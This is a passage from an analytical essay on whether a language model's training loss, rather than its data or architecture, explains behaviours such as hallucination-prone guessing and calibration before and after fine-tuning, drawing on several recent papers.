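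Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis applies to any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts the next word. This makes the result more general but weakens it as an argument for privileging the next-token objective in particular.

### Why models keep guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are usually tested. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better.

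They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and subtracting points for mistakes. With a threshold of $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, an answer that has probability $q$ of being right earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. At $t=0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, and a random birthday loses almost 9 points on average.

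Of all the results here, this one depends least on the data. When answers are marked only right or wrong, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question, whatever the test-taker knows, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. But this describes an ideal test-taker, and a trained model may fall short of that. The test score is also not the training objective, so Kalai and colleagues have to assume that developers train their models to do well on these tests. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the industry. How often the guesses are wrong still depends on what the model has learned.

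### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

If training leaves no easy way to improve the loss, base models should also be calibrated in the answers they give. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. For each question, the researchers collected 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

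Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, in every family and at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimisation, whose loss is not a proper scoring rule. This fits the theory, though the last version had also trained on different data.

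Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect. In OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, even where accuracy improves. It attributes the pattern partly to the conversational format, because fine-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

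This is the best prediction from the loss so far. It specifies a feature in advance, the feature appears across architectures and sizes, and the prediction doesn't require knowing which facts the corpus contains. It holds only if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text and the model can anticipate its own answer before it starts writing. When the researchers changed only the prompt, asking the same base models to reason step by step about mathematics, calibration broke down. On school problems the models were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but appeared in too small a share of the 50 attempts.

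### Setting what counts as an error

Even where the loss alone predicts little, it may contribute a standard of success to an explanation, which data and architecture can't. On the standard philosophical view of functions, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out, the function of a heart is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did. This history is why a heart that doesn't pump blood is failing at something and a stone isn't. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) looks to training for a history that fixes what counts as success for a language model.

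In pretraining, the loss and the data together determine which answers score well, because the loss compares each answer with a target taken from a text. The architecture doesn't help determine this. The case for crediting the loss alone is stronger in reinforcement learning, where a fixed rule can check whether a program runs without comparing it with a reference answer.

Pretraining also rewards a model for matching its training text, even where the text is false. If a web page gives the wrong birthday for someone, a model that predicts the right one is penalised. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, who suggest that human feedback can give a model functions concerned with the state of the world, which are hard to find in pretraining. If so, the errors that users care about depend on later objectives and on the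 judgements of the people who gave the feedback.

### Selecting changes to the weights

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss, much as a toad's internal states have their function because such states helped its ancestors catch flies. Data and architecture affect which changes to the weights lower the loss, but lowering the loss is the criterion those changes have to meet. I think this role gives the loss its best claim to be different in kind from data and architecture.

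The training objective alone doesn't explain how the useful parts of a network differ in function, because they all meet the same criterion. Hearts and eyes both helped animals to reproduce, but we have to mention blood and light to explain how their functions differ. Likewise, a network trained on records of a board game may come to represent the board, because the position helps to predict the next move. Training with the same loss on recipes would not favour such a representation. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) allows for these differences with "ultimate functions", the broader goals a model achieves through next-token prediction, but also asks whether training is the right kind of selection to confer functions.

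Different changes to a model can lower the loss equally well, as with the narrow and broad solutions in emergent misalignment. The objective alone then doesn't determine which change training produces, but the architecture and the optimiser can. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) cites evidence that the choice of optimiser affects a model's internal representations, but regards its influence as less direct than the objective's because a finished model no longer uses the optimiser. A finished model doesn't compute its loss either, although it still produces the probabilities that the loss scored.

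Functions have another limit as explanations of behaviour. On the standard view, a creature that came into existence by chance would have no functions because it has no history of selection, which *Making AI Intelligible* calls an arguably bad result. If two networks had identical weights, one through training and the other through a freak accident, they would give the same answers to every prompt, though only the trained one would have functions. The training history explains how the weights came about, but once the weights are known, it doesn't help predict what the network will do.

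### Explaining what different models share

If models trained on different text share a property, the text can't easily explain it, but the loss sometimes can, as with calibration. A shared architecture can also explain similarities. Convolutional networks trained on four different image collections all produced mosaics of local patches because of limits built into their design. Shared data can explain similarities too, as when diffusion models trained on the same data produced nearly the same images despite having different architectures and losses.

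A feature shared by models with the same training objective is weak evidence that the objective caused it. Four of the five models in the cipher tests did best at a shift of 13. They shared a next-word objective, but all of them had also been trained on a great deal of internet text, which is the better explanation. To attribute a feature to the loss, researchers need to change the loss and see whether the feature disappears. Calibration comes close to passing this test, but the proof covers any proper scoring rule, so calibration should be attributed to the whole class rather than to one particular loss.

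### Being a compact thing to change

The objective may be the easiest thing to change for someone who wants different behaviour, because a loss fits on one line while a training corpus can run to trillions of words. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), for instance, tries to repair calibration by adding a second reward to the usual one for correct answers. The second reward encourages the model's sampled answers to agree with each other when they are right and discourages agreement on wrong ones, an effect that would be hard to get by choosing training documents.

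But other short changes have had large effects. A sentence added to the training prompts determined whether GPT-4.1 kept speaking Spanish. A different position encoding let a small model recall reversed facts nearly every time. Developers can also change data with a short rule, such as removing every document that mentions a subject. Some objectives aren't compact, such as a reward model with billions of weights.

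The best argument for privileging the training objective is that no other ingredient plays all four roles. That seems right, and it makes the loss a sensible place to start when a model's training data are secret. The best objection is that even a one-line change to the loss has no fixed effect. Replacing log loss with $1-p$ helped with mathematics but hurt with puzzles drawn in text characters, and a developer could predict which would happen only by knowing what the model had already learned from its data.
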